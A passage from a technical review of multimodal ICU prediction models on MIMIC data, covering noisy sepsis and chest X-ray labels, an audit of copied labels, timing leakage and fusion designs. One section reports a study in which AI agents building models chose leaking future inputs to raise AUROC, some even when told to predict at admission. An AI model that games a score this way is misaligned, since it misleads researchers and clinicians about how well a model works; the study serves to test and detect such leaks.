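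Most uncoded sepsis cases lack a code because doctors did not write "sepsis" in their notes. In the 10,334 charts sampled for *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, doctors had written the word in only 29% of the uncoded cases, compared with 88.9% of the coded ones. A model trained on these codes therefore partly learns to predict whether doctors will write the word. Adding codes for infection and organ failure identifies more cases but still misses many septic patients. In *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria*, a broad list of such codes had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 85%.

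Researchers can label patients by applying clinical criteria to the record instead of using codes. Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition, requires a suspected infection and acute organ dysfunction, measured as a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. *A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) compares the two approaches in more than 22,000 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV. The code-based definitions selected mostly the same patients as one another, but Sepsis-3 selected a considerably different group. The choice of label also changed how well the prediction models performed.

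In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, which uses MIMIC-IV, 10,175 of 96,992 emergency patients met Sepsis-3. A larger group of 11,645 did not meet it but later had a sepsis code or a positive culture, and the researchers left them unlabelled in training because their status was unclear. Under a different set of surveillance criteria, only 6,704 patients were positive. Some recent work on MIMIC-IV, such as *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, still uses codes alone to label sepsis.

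Sepsis-3 is also an imperfect label. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* compares it with working diagnoses from a survey of 738 ICU cases. By those diagnoses, 42.6% of the patients had sepsis, but only 33.6% met Sepsis-3. Even if every patient who met the criteria had sepsis, the criteria would have missed about a fifth of the cases. "Suspected infection" also depends on what doctors do, because researchers usually infer it from orders for antibiotics and cultures. In the Berlin ICU data used for *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, all 4,134 stays with sepsis included at least three days of antibiotics, compared with 3% of the others. This suggests that the antibiotics are part of the label. Like MultiCardioNet, a model that predicts this label is partly predicting a prescription.

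When a blood test can define a condition, researchers can check diagnosis codes against the test result. A code for low sodium or a low platelet count is rarely wrong, but most admissions with the abnormal result have no such code. Hospitals with similar patients can code the same abnormality at very different rates.

Outside intensive care, *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared blood results with recorded diagnoses in the UK Biobank, a research cohort that took blood from all participants at enrolment, whether or not a doctor wanted a test. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The equivalent figures were 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. An abnormal result is not yet a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably ignore a borderline one. ICU patients also have far more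 blood tests than the public, so these rates do not carry over to MIMIC. But the gaps were not random, since anaemia was recorded within five years more often for participants from deprived areas and for non-white participants, and its severity did not explain the difference.

Labels can also come from the diagnoses in discharge summaries. Schwethelm and colleagues used software to extract these diagnoses, and three doctors who checked the results judged 97.1% correct. This figure measures how accurately the software copied the text, so diagnoses left out of the summary are still missing from the labels.

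### An audit of copied labels

Researchers can introduce further errors when they turn codes into labels for images. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) traced such errors in a published dataset built from MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR. They first used the dataset to compare ways of handling rare diagnoses, such as oversampling, which repeats or synthesises positive cases during training. They then checked the labels against the original tables.

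The dataset has 29,083 radiographs, one per hospital admission, from 10,479 patients. The task is to predict eight diagnoses from the image, from 11 record variables such as age and heart rate, or from both. Bui and colleagues found a rule that reproduced all eight labels for all but two patients. The rule takes one admission per patient, searches the titles of that admission's diagnosis codes for keywords, and gives the resulting labels to all of that patient's radiographs. The chosen admission is the patient's last row in the file, which is not in date order.

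Only 36.0% of the radiographs have labels from their own admission. Another 31.9% have labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one, so a clear radiograph can have a pneumonia label because the patient became ill years later. When Bui and colleagues applied the labelling keywords to each radiograph's own admission, at least one label changed for 10,707 radiographs (36.8%).

The keywords also matched codes that did not establish the labelled condition. "Tuberculosis" matched codes for a positive skin test and for a past history of the disease, and only 11.1% of the patients labelled positive for tuberculosis had a diagnosis of it. The lung cancer label included malignant tumours anywhere in the body. The most common match for "fracture" was "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture". Bui and colleagues wrote stricter rules to exclude such matches.

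| Target | Positive patients with a fitting code | Positive radiographs, original labels | Positive radiographs, own admission and stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 89.5% | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| Lung cancer | 14.4% | 26.8% | 3.5% |
| Fracture | 75.6% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Bronchitis | 100% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Arthritis | 99.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Lung infection | 5.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Tuberculosis | 11.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
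| Scoliosis | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The copying also allowed the models to identify patients. In the first version of the benchmark, Bui and colleagues split the radiographs at random, and 76.9% of the test radiographs came from patients who also appeared in the training or validation set. Each patient had the same 11 record values on every image, and very few patients shared all 11 with anyone else. A model that memorised these values could therefore use them to identify a patient and retrieve the label.

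The scores in this benchmark are F2 scores. F2 combines precision and recall and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In counts, F2 equals 5*TP* / (5*TP* + 4*FN* + *FP*), where *TP* is the number of true alarms, *FN* the number of missed cases and *FP* the number of false alarms. A missed case counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator. For the earlier example of 80 true alarms, 20 missed deaths and 180 false alarms, F2 is 400/660, or 0.61. A program that flagged all 1,000 patients would score 500/1,400, or 0.36, so an F2 score means little without this comparison. Like F1, F2 does not necessarily give the highest score to a model that predicts the true probabilities. Bui and colleagues report the average F2 over the eight diagnoses.

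The best models in the first version used only the record variables and reached an F2 of 0.737. Bui and colleagues then built a lookup table, with no learning, that scored 0.717. For each test radiograph, it copied the labels of an earlier radiograph with the same 11 values, or predicted negative if there was none. The record models scored 0.930 on test radiographs from patients who were also in the development data and 0.322 on those from new patients. Flagging every new patient as positive would have scored 0.335.

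They then repeated the experiment with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The table gives F2 for the main inputs. Correcting the labels changes how common each diagnosis is, so each score should be compared with the first row of its own column.

| Input | Original labels, random split | Original labels, split by patient | Own-admission labels, split by patient | Stricter labels, split by patient |
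|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flag everyone) | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.186 |
| 11 record variables | 0.791 | 0.280 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| Image (RAD-DINO) | – | 0.296 | 0.316 | 0.240 |
| Record variables and image | – | 0.298 | 0.318 | 0.245 |
| Age and earlier diagnoses | – | – | 0.439 | 0.371 |
| Age, earlier diagnoses and image | – | – | 0.444 | 0.384 |

Several of the first findings disappeared. Predictions from the record variables were no better than flagging every patient. Models made of many decision trees had beaten logistic regression by a wide margin, but they lost that lead because it had come from memorising patients. No method for handling rare diagnoses improved the average F2 by more than 0.01.

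The images remained useful under the stricter labels, and for lung cancer their value became much clearer. RAD-DINO is an image encoder, a network that turns a radiograph into a list of numbers for another model to use. With it, the AUROC was 0.650 when the label covered any cancer and 0.818 when it covered only cancers that began in the lung. The two scores are for different tasks, and the stricter label is a rarer target. Still, a chest radiograph shows little about tumours elsewhere in the body, so the broader label probably hid much of what the images could reveal.

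The strongest input was the list of diagnoses from earlier admissions. Adding the image raised F2 slightly, possibly by chance, and raised AUROC with the stricter labels from 0.713 to 0.762. That gain is hard to interpret because the training list for RAD-DINO, the image encoder, contains 96.6% of the radiographs in the dataset. RAD-DINO was trained without labels, so it could not have memorised diagnoses, but it may represent images from its training better than new ones. Splitting the data by patient in later training does not remove this overlap.

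Only 228 patients had no image in RAD-DINO's training list, too few for a separate test. Bui and colleagues therefore also used DenseNet, an encoder trained on Stanford's CheXpert radiographs and not on the Boston images. With the stricter labels, DenseNet still scored higher than flagging everyone (F2 of 0.209 against 0.186), but it did not significantly improve on the earlier diagnoses. The two encoders also differ in design, so comparing them cannot show how much of RAD-DINO's advantage came from training on the Boston images.

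The poor result for records does not support a general conclusion either, because oxygen saturation was missing for 93.8% of the radiographs and heart rate for 75.9%, and Bui and colleagues did not correct the timing of these values. CareBench's hourly measurements are a far richer input. The stricter labels still come from keyword rules applied to billing codes, and no clinician checked them.

### Findings extracted from radiology reports

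Bui and colleagues also tested labels that software had extracted from each radiograph's report. With these labels, the record models' F2 was only 0.021 higher under a random split than under a split by patient, probably because a patient's images no longer shared one copied label. However, report labels also contain errors.

The usual tool for extracting labels from chest X-ray reports is the CheXpert labeller, a rule-based program that marks each of 14 categories, mostly findings, as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Errors can enter when the radiologist reads the image or words the report, and when the program interprets the report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a MIMIC-CXR image that the program labelled positive for pneumonia even though the report concluded there was no sign of it.

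Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to judge the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images, 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 51.7% of the labels and the other with 59.1%. Agreement was 80% and 95% for an enlarged heart, but only 45% and 40% for pneumonia. These figures mainly measure how often a positive label is right, so they are not error rates for the whole database, where most labels for any one finding are negative.

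The radiologists agreed least with the lung cancer labels, at 15% and 30%. Part of this disagreement may come from renaming, because the CheXpert labeller has no category for lung cancer and its nearest is "lung lesion". Without those 20 images, overall agreement rises to 59% and 65%. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on 20% of the images, mostly where one accepted the finding and the other saw nothing or could not tell. Where at least one of them rejected a label, the written report supported the radiologist in 61 cases and the label in eight. The program's processing of the text therefore caused much of the error.

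Park, Sayres and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels*, ran a larger check that compared labels with the reports alone. They used a medical language model on the same reports to find disagreements with CheXpert, and three radiologists then reviewed 1,378 disputed labels. The language model was right in 66% of cases, CheXpert in 19% and neither in 15%. For consolidation, however, CheXpert was right in 68% of the disputed cases.

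The 19% comes from a sample with far more errors than the database as a whole, because Park and colleagues chose labels on which the two programs disagreed. They also note that in a separate set of 687 reports, CheXpert agreed with a radiologist on more than 90% of labels for most findings. But on the 263 labels that appear in both sets, the two sets of human labels agreed less than half the time, mostly because the radiologist had marked a finding as not mentioned. The instructions given to reviewers can therefore change which label counts as correct.

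Labels extracted accurately from a radiology report can still differ from what the image shows. In Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, two language models extracted findings from reports, and 17 chest radiologists checked those findings against the images without seeing the reports. For 619 of 1,000 radiographs, at least two of the three reviewers did not fully agree with the list of findings. The standard was strict, since one doubtful finding counted as disagreement, and the sample contained many complex cases. The radiologists agreed well with one another on most findings but much less on airspace opacity, the hazy white areas that can indicate pneumonia, which limits how certain any labelling program can be about that finding.

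### Noisy labels in training and in testing

Label errors may matter less than these figures suggest. Rafferty and Rajan, who are critical of the report labels, still call such noise "sufficient for training". Suppose coders miss a share *m* of patients with a disease and wrongly code a share *f* of those without it, both at random. A patient whose true risk is *p* then has a positive label with probability:

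*f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × *p*

As long as *f* and *m* add up to less than 1, the chance of a positive label rises with *p*. If *m* is 66% and *f* is 0.5%, patients with true risks of 10% and 60% have a 4% and 21% chance of a positive label. A model trained on enough of these labels would still rank the patients correctly, but its probabilities would be far too low. Many cheap labels can therefore be more useful than a few expensive ones.

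The argument depends on the errors being random, but the errors that Jeong and colleagues measured were not. Among participants with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 20% of the tenth that a model rated least likely to have a recorded diagnosis had one, compared with 98% of the tenth it rated most likely. A model trained on records can learn this pattern and rank people partly by their contact with doctors. When Jeong and colleagues chose which undiagnosed people to test, they found 23% to 29% fewer cases with such models than with models trained on the blood results. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues similarly argue, as *Sepsis in silico* describes, that imperfect sepsis labels may produce poor models. They trained theirs on 375 emergency visits labelled by an 18-member expert committee.

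In testing, even random errors distort the result. If a model's true AUROC is *A*, its AUROC against randomly wrong labels is:

0.5 + (*PPV* + *NPV* − 1) × (*A* − 0.5)

*PPV* is the share of positive labels that are correct, and *NPV* is the share of negative labels that are correct. In the sepsis chart review, PPV was about 0.83 and NPV about 0.98 across all hospital patients. If the errors were random, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.82. A larger test set would narrow the confidence interval around 0.82 but would not move the estimate closer to 0.90.

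Selective errors in the labels can make a model look better than it is. When the training and test labels come from the same source, a model can score higher by reproducing the source's mistakes. If a labelling program marks pneumonia whenever the word appears in a report, an image model could score well by recognising patients whom doctors examine for pneumonia. A text model that receives the report could do so even more easily by detecting the word. Selective errors can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Among the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood showed anaemia at the time.

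Researchers can therefore train on unchecked labels if they test on checked ones, but checked test sets are small. The benchmark by Wei and colleagues has 200 radiographs. If a finding were present in 20 of them, an AUROC of 0.85 would have an uncertainty of about ±0.11 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, which is too wide to compare most models. Experts can also check a random sample of labels from a large test set to estimate *PPV* and *NPV*. If the sample is large enough to divide by age, sex or ward, it can also show whether labelling errors are more common in some patient groups.

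## Inputs that did not exist at prediction time

Researchers who train a model on past records have data from the whole stay, including what staff wrote after the patient had gone home or died. They can take the label from any time after the prediction, but using later information as an input is leakage, so they have to reconstruct what the record contained at the prediction time.

Suppose a patient enters the ICU at 02:00 on a Monday, and a model must predict at 08:00 whether the patient will die in hospital. The times in this table are illustrative, but the order of events is typical.

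| Item | Time it describes | Time staff could see it | Usable at 08:00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes from an earlier admission | Last year | Last year | Yes |
| Heart rate | Monday 04:00 | Monday 04:40 | Yes |
| Reason for ordering a chest radiograph | Monday 06:50 | Monday 06:50 | Yes |
| Chest radiograph | Monday 07:10 | Monday 07:15 | Yes |
| Lactate level in a blood sample | Monday 07:30 | Monday 08:20 | No |
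| Radiologist's reading of the radiograph | Monday 07:10 | Monday 10:00 | No |
| Length of the ICU stay | Monday to Friday | Friday | No |
| Discharge summary | Whole hospital stay | After discharge | No |
| Diagnosis codes for this admission | Whole hospital stay | After discharge | No |

Keeping only the entries dated before 08:00 would not remove all five unusable items. The lactate level and the radiologist's reading would remain because they are recorded under the times of the sample and the examination, both before 08:00. The length of stay and the diagnosis codes have no timestamps, so a date filter does not apply to them.

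### Charting time and filing time

MIMIC stores two times for most entries. The charting time (charttime) is the moment an entry describes, and the filing time (storetime) is the moment it entered the record. *Patient identifiers*, a page of MIMIC's documentation, traces the difference to paper charts, on which nurses recorded observations in hourly blocks. Nurses still do this in electronic charts, so a measurement from 04:23 often has a charting time of 04:00. Staff must also validate each entry, so a heart rate charted at 04:00 may not enter the record until 04:40. Occasionally the filing time comes first, as when a nurse assesses a patient's consciousness at 03:50 and charts the score under 04:00.

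For a laboratory result, the charting time is usually when staff took the sample. The filing time is when clinicians could see the result, according to MIMIC's description of its laboratory table.

Ismukhamedova and colleagues required both the charting time and the filing time to fall within their six-hour window. The filing-time rule removed 11.0% of the bedside chart entries and 10.4% of the laboratory results that a filter on charting time alone would have kept. They exempted entries with no filing time, fewer than 0.5% of each kind, from this rule because a missing timestamp is not evidence of late filing.

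These percentages are shares of the data and do not measure how much a score would rise. They also depend on the length of the window. If entries are spread evenly, an average filing delay of 40 minutes removes 11% of them from a six-hour window but only 1.4% from a 48-hour window. Filing delays therefore matter most for early predictions and for models that update every hour, which rely heavily on the latest values.

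The rule is stricter than bedside practice for some measurements. A nurse sees the heart rate on the monitor long before validating it. Software connected to the monitor could also use it at that point, but software that reads only the record would have to wait for the validated value. To choose the right cut-off, researchers need to know which source the finished model would use.

Some MIMIC columns hold a date without a time, and the database shows the time as 00:00. Treating 00:00 as the actual time makes an entry from 22:00 appear 22 hours too early.

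Some timing errors have little effect on results. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ICU records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its inputs included the type of each clinical note, but not the text, timestamped to when the care took place. For 10.15% of the notes, this timestamp was earlier than the note's creation. Moving every note to its filing time lowered the comparison model's average AUROC over 44 tasks from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about as much as it varied between two training runs. Note types apparently had little predictive value for that model.

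### Billing codes

Diagnosis codes are a far more serious leak, because coders assign them when they already know how the stay ended. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 422,534 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, and trained three kinds of model to predict death from the codes of the same admission, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression and, for two methods that combine decision trees, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for random forest.

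The most influential codes explain these scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The brain death code already reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Random forest and XGBoost also relied heavily on the code for a do-not-resuscitate order.

Removing codes for obviously fatal conditions would probably not solve the problem, because codes for harmless conditions can also carry information about how the stay went. One of XGBoost's 20 most important codes was for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor conditions when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

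They also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, chosen in order of citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. They did not measure how much this inflated each study's result. Using codes only to identify patients with diabetes probably inflated a result much less than using all of them. But an AUROC from any of the 37 is weak evidence of how well the model could predict during a stay.

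Staff know some diagnoses on the first day, such as a broken leg, burns or long-standing diabetes. MIMIC doesn't show which diagnoses were known then, because it keeps only the final list of codes. Codes from earlier admissions avoid this problem, and earlier diagnoses were the strongest input in Bui and colleagues' audit of copied labels.

### Length of stay and other totals

A patient's total length of stay is not known until discharge, but it looks like an ordinary administrative field, and MIMIC keeps ICU admission and discharge times in the same table. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) report finding this leak in their own earlier work. Their model predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay, but its inputs included the total length of the stay, along with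 age and sex. Every patient had stayed at least 48 hours, and patients with longer stays were more likely to die, so the total gave the model information about the outcome.

When Uddin and colleagues removed length of stay from the inputs, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, and from 0.840 to 0.820 in a simpler version of the network. They rescaled age and sex at the same time, so the drop of about 0.02 is only a rough estimate of the leak's effect. Still, a drop of that size is as large as many differences that researchers report between competing models.

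Some less obvious inputs also depend on events after the prediction time, such as the highest lactate level of the whole stay, the total number of blood tests, and a time axis that runs from 0 at admission to 1 at discharge.

### Clinical text

Text is the riskiest modality because one document, unlike a heart rate reading, can mix information from different times. A discharge summary can describe a patient's symptoms on arrival and their death two weeks later under a single timestamp. According to MIMIC's description of its notes, the charting time is usually the best guide to the period a note covers, but staff may not have finished writing the note by then. The filing time is usually when they completed and signed it.

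MIMIC-IV's only free text is discharge summaries and radiology reports, so researchers have few safe text inputs. Ismukhamedova and colleagues checked whether any discharge summaries could be used in the first six hours. Of 94,458 ICU stays, 1,211 had a summary with a charting time in that period, but in 98.6% of these the filing time was later. The patient died in 34.85% of the 1,211 stays, compared with 12.02% of all stays. The presence of a summary alone could therefore let a model identify a group with almost three times the average risk of death. One likely reason for the higher death rate is that patients who die soon after arrival have summaries dated the same day.

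These stays are 1.3% of the total, so including their summaries might change an overall score only slightly. The leak would be larger with a 48-hour window, because many more patients leave or die in that time.

AgentRx keeps only the patient's earlier history from the discharge summary. This removes most of the risk of using later information, but the doctor wrote that history after the stay and may have included a disease that staff discovered during the stay.

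Radiology reports are safer because radiologists usually file them within hours, but each report has parts written at different times. The clinician writes the clinical indication, which gives the reason for the examination, before anyone reads the image. The radiologist writes the findings and the impression (a short conclusion) afterwards. A model meant to help read a new radiograph can therefore use only the indication from that image's report, while a model that predicts death at hour 48 can use any full report filed by then.

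### Reports that supply both the input and the label

A different problem arises when the report is both a model input and the source of the label, because the model then only has to find the phrase that the labelling software found. Checking timestamps does not help, because the task is circular no matter when the report was filed.

Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design in Multi-Image Chest*, measured the effect on 15,000 chest examinations from ReXGradient-160K, a public collection separate from MIMIC and not limited to intensive care. The labelling program CheXbert extracted five labels, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, from the findings and impression. Shahid and Iqbal then trained models to predict these labels from different inputs. They also tried masking the names of the five conditions, their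 synonyms and phrases describing them. The scores are averages over the five labels.

| Input | Exists before the image is read? | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Yes | 0.643 | 0.117 |
| Two images | Yes | 0.694 | 0.131 |
| Indication | Yes | 0.749 | 0.223 |
| Two images and indication | Yes | 0.780 | 0.231 |
| Findings and impression | No | 0.979 | 0.836 |
| Findings and impression, masked | No | 0.973 | 0.749 |
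| Two images, findings and impression | No | 0.953 | 0.699 |

Masking the names of conditions in the report barely lowered the AUROC, because a report can still describe a condition by its location, severity or treatment. Deleting keywords is therefore a poor remedy. Adding the images to the report made the predictions worse. CheXbert had assigned the labels from the text alone, so the text contained everything needed to reproduce them, and the images mostly added noise.

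The indication also outperformed two images, but this comparison is less reliable. Shahid and Iqbal used an image network trained on everyday photographs and did not adapt it to radiographs, so a better network might outperform the indication. Only seven indications in the 1,349 test examinations mentioned a target condition, so the indication's score did not come from naming the answer. It probably came from symptoms, known diseases and the clinician's suspicions. These are all legitimate inputs, but if so, the score partly reflects the clinician's judgement.

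Discharge summaries and billing codes create the same circularity. Coders choose MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes, so a model that predicts the 25 phenotypes from a discharge summary largely repeats the coders' work.

### How much leakage inflates a score

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, measured how much several leaks together inflated a model's performance. They predicted death in hospital for 430,731 adult admissions in MIMIC-IV, with a prediction time 24 hours after admission. The leaking inputs were length of stay, procedures and laboratory values from later in the stay. They trained a model with these inputs, then retrained it without them, which lowered the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07.

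A leaked input can raise AUPRC much more than AUROC. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model ranks 300 survivors above all the deaths and the other 9,500 survivors below them. The AUROC is 0.97, because each death ranks above 97% of the survivors. The AUPRC is about 0.23, because the 300 patients ranked highest all survived. If a leaked input moves the 200 deaths to the top, both measures rise to 1, a gain of 0.03 in AUROC and 0.77 in AUPRC.

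The gap is widest when deaths are rare, as in this cohort, where 2.0% of patients died. The same leaks would probably raise AUPRC by less in an ICU cohort with a death rate above 10%. Still, a small change in AUROC, such as the 0.02 that Uddin and colleagues found, does not show that a leak was harmless.

Leakage also exaggerates how useful a model would be. At a risk threshold of 5%, the model with leaks had a net benefit of 0.0138, equivalent to 138 correct alarms and no false alarms per 10,000 admissions. After retraining, the net benefit was equivalent to 85 correct alarms.

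Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, whose records mark which diagnoses were present on admission. They treated those diagnoses as valid inputs, which may be too generous because a disease can be present on admission but not yet recognised.

### AI agents that build clinical models

Researchers increasingly let AI agents choose a model's inputs and write its code. Bao and colleagues tested whether such agents introduce leaks. Each agent could use Python to explore an artificial dataset of hospital admissions before choosing the inputs. In one version of the task, agents were told to maximise AUROC but were given no prediction time. In the other, they were also told to predict at admission and use no later information. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent chose a leaking input.

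| Agent | Test date (2026) | No prediction time stated | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the first version of the task, nobody had told the agents when the prediction would be made, so their use of later inputs does not show disobedience. A simple program that added whichever input most improved the score selected the same leaked inputs, whether the score was AUROC or AUPRC. The newer agents followed the timing rule in every run, though ten runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. Claude Fable 5.1 identified that the late inputs raised the AUROC and left them out without being told to, but three runs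 in a slightly different set-up are too few for a firm comparison.

Instructions to an agent should therefore state the prediction time, and a separate check should confirm that the agent used only inputs available by then. A filter that searched for suspicious column names caught every leak until Bao and colleagues renamed the columns, after which it caught none. A check of where each input came from still caught every leak after the renaming. This check treats a calculated input as available only if every column behind it was available, and it rejects any calculated input whose sources are not declared. A false declaration can still let a leak through, and no clinicians have yet validated the check's rules about when each input becomes available.

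### Auditing the timing of each modality

To audit a model's inputs, the researcher first writes down a prediction time for every stay, such as six hours after ICU admission. For each input, they then list the source table, the time the entry describes and the time it became available. A calculated input is assigned the latest time among its sources. The table gives a rule for each kind of data in MIMIC-IV and the databases linked to it.

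| Data | Keep an entry if | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and other bedside charting | Charting and filing times are both before the prediction time | Using the charting time alone |
| Laboratory results | The filing time is before the prediction time | Using the time of the blood sample |
| Radiographs | Staff took the image before the prediction time | Taking the last image of the stay |
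| Radiology reports | The filing time is before the prediction time and the report did not supply the label | Masking keywords instead of removing the report |
| Discharge summaries | They come from an earlier admission and staff had filed them | Trusting the charting time |
| Diagnosis codes | They come from an earlier admission that coders had finished processing | Using the codes of the current admission |
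| Demographics and administrative data | Staff knew them at admission | Including length of stay or discharge destination |

The rule for radiographs would exclude some of the images that MedFuse accepted for its mortality task. Laboratory results need checking in two tables. According to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, the hospital's systems copy many of them into the bedside chart, so a late result removed from one table may remain in the other. Researchers should treat entries with only a date as available at the end of that day, and should report how many entries had no filing time and how they handled them.

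Three tests on the finished dataset can catch what the rules miss. The first compares death rates between patients with and without each type of document or measurement. A large difference may only mean that doctors order a test for sicker patients, but it can also expose a document written after the outcome, as it did with the discharge summaries. The second trains a model on each group of inputs alone. If a model using diagnosis codes without any vital signs reaches an AUROC of 0.97, the researcher should check the most influential codes. The third retrains the full model without any input whose timing is in doubt and reports the change in both AUROC and AUPRC. In the second and third tests, no patient should appear in both the training and test data.

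## How models combine the modalities

A multimodal model has an encoder for each modality. It fuses the encoders' outputs, called representations, and calculates a probability from the result. Published methods use similar encoders and differ mainly in how they fuse the representations and train the model.

### One prediction from start to finish

One prediction task is to estimate, 48 hours after ICU admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The patient's measurements first go onto a regular time grid, with gaps filled from earlier values. Some columns consist mostly of these filled values, since in CareBench heart rate is missing from 5% of the entries, temperature from 72% and blood glucose from 79%. Yin and colleagues then scale each measurement by subtracting its median and dividing by its interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A typing error,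 such as a heart rate entered as 1,200, barely changes either number. For heart rate the interquartile range is 24 beats per minute, so with a median of 84, a reading of 120 becomes 1.5.

In MedFuse, Hayat and colleagues divide 48 hours of records into two-hour steps, each with 17 measurements. Expanding categories such as coma scores into separate columns gives 76 numbers per step, or 1,824 in total. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) encodes the records by processing the steps in order and updating an internal memory at each one. Its final state, a list of 256 numbers, represents the records. Other models use a transformer, which compares all the time steps with one another directly.

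The image encoder is usually a ResNet, a network that passes small learned filters over the image. MedFuse first shrinks the radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which can blur thin lines such as the edge of a collapsed lung. Its ResNet then outputs 512 numbers. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) splits a patient's notes into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), runs each piece through a language model trained on clinical text, and averages the results. If only one of 20 pieces mentions a new bleed, that piece makes up 5% of the average.

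The modalities also have to match in time. CareBench uses the latest suitable radiograph before the prediction time, but a model that updates every hour has to reuse old images. In *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, Lu and Nemati (2026) predict the need for a ventilator and carry each radiograph forward until a newer one arrives. Their network also receives the time since staff took each charted measurement and learns to shrink old values. Their equations don't include this correction for images, so yesterday's clear radiograph can still lower the predicted risk after a patient has inhaled vomit.

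After fusion, the final layer multiplies each number in the fused representation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum *z* is the log-odds of death, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a *z* of −2 gives 12%. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its predicted probabilities closer to the recorded outcomes.

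### Early, joint and late fusion

Researchers usually classify methods for fusing modalities by the stage at which the model combines them. In these formulas, *x_e* represents the records, *x_c* the chest radiograph, *f_e* and *f_c* their encoders, and *F* a network that outputs log-odds. Square brackets join two lists end to end.

Early fusion: *p* = σ(*F*([*x_e*; *x_c*]))

Joint (intermediate) fusion: *p* = σ(*F*([*f_e*(*x_e*); *f_c*(*x_c*)])), with *F* and both encoders trained together

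Late fusion: *p* = *w* × *p_e* + (1 − *w*) × *p_c*, where *p_e* and *p_c* come from two separate models

Early fusion can in principle represent any relationship between a pixel and a blood pressure reading, but the 50,176 pixels would outweigh the 1,824 record values, and a matched cohort of a few thousand patients is too small for a model to learn which of them matter. Hayat and colleagues use the term "early fusion" for a compromise in which they train the encoders separately, freeze them and fit only the layers that follow. A frozen image encoder cannot learn to detect a detail that matters only in combination with the records.

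Late fusion fails when the meaning of a finding depends on the other modality. In Yin and colleagues' example of pneumonia, a white patch on the radiograph suggests a bacterial infection if the patient has a fever, a high white cell count and low oxygen. Without those signs, it suggests an airless part of the lung or an old change. If the patch raises the image model's probability from 10% to 50% and the two models have equal weight, it adds 20 percentage points to the combined estimate with or without those signs. The advantage of late fusion is that the records model can still produce an estimate when there is no radiograph.

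Joint fusion can represent this kind of dependence if *F* has at least one hidden layer. If *F* is a single weighted sum, the log-odds are a records term plus an image term, so the patch multiplies the odds of pneumonia by the same factor in every patient. The main weakness of joint fusion is modality imbalance, in which training improves one encoder but leaves the other undertrained.

Papers use these names inconsistently. CareBench's "late fusion" model joins the two representations and trains the encoders and classifier together, a design that Hayat and colleagues call joint fusion.

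### Recurrent fusion in MedFuse

MedFuse treats the two representations as a very short sequence. A learned projection first reduces the image's 512 numbers to 256, to match the records. Another LSTM then reads the records, followed by the image, and updates its memory each time. The update for the image is:

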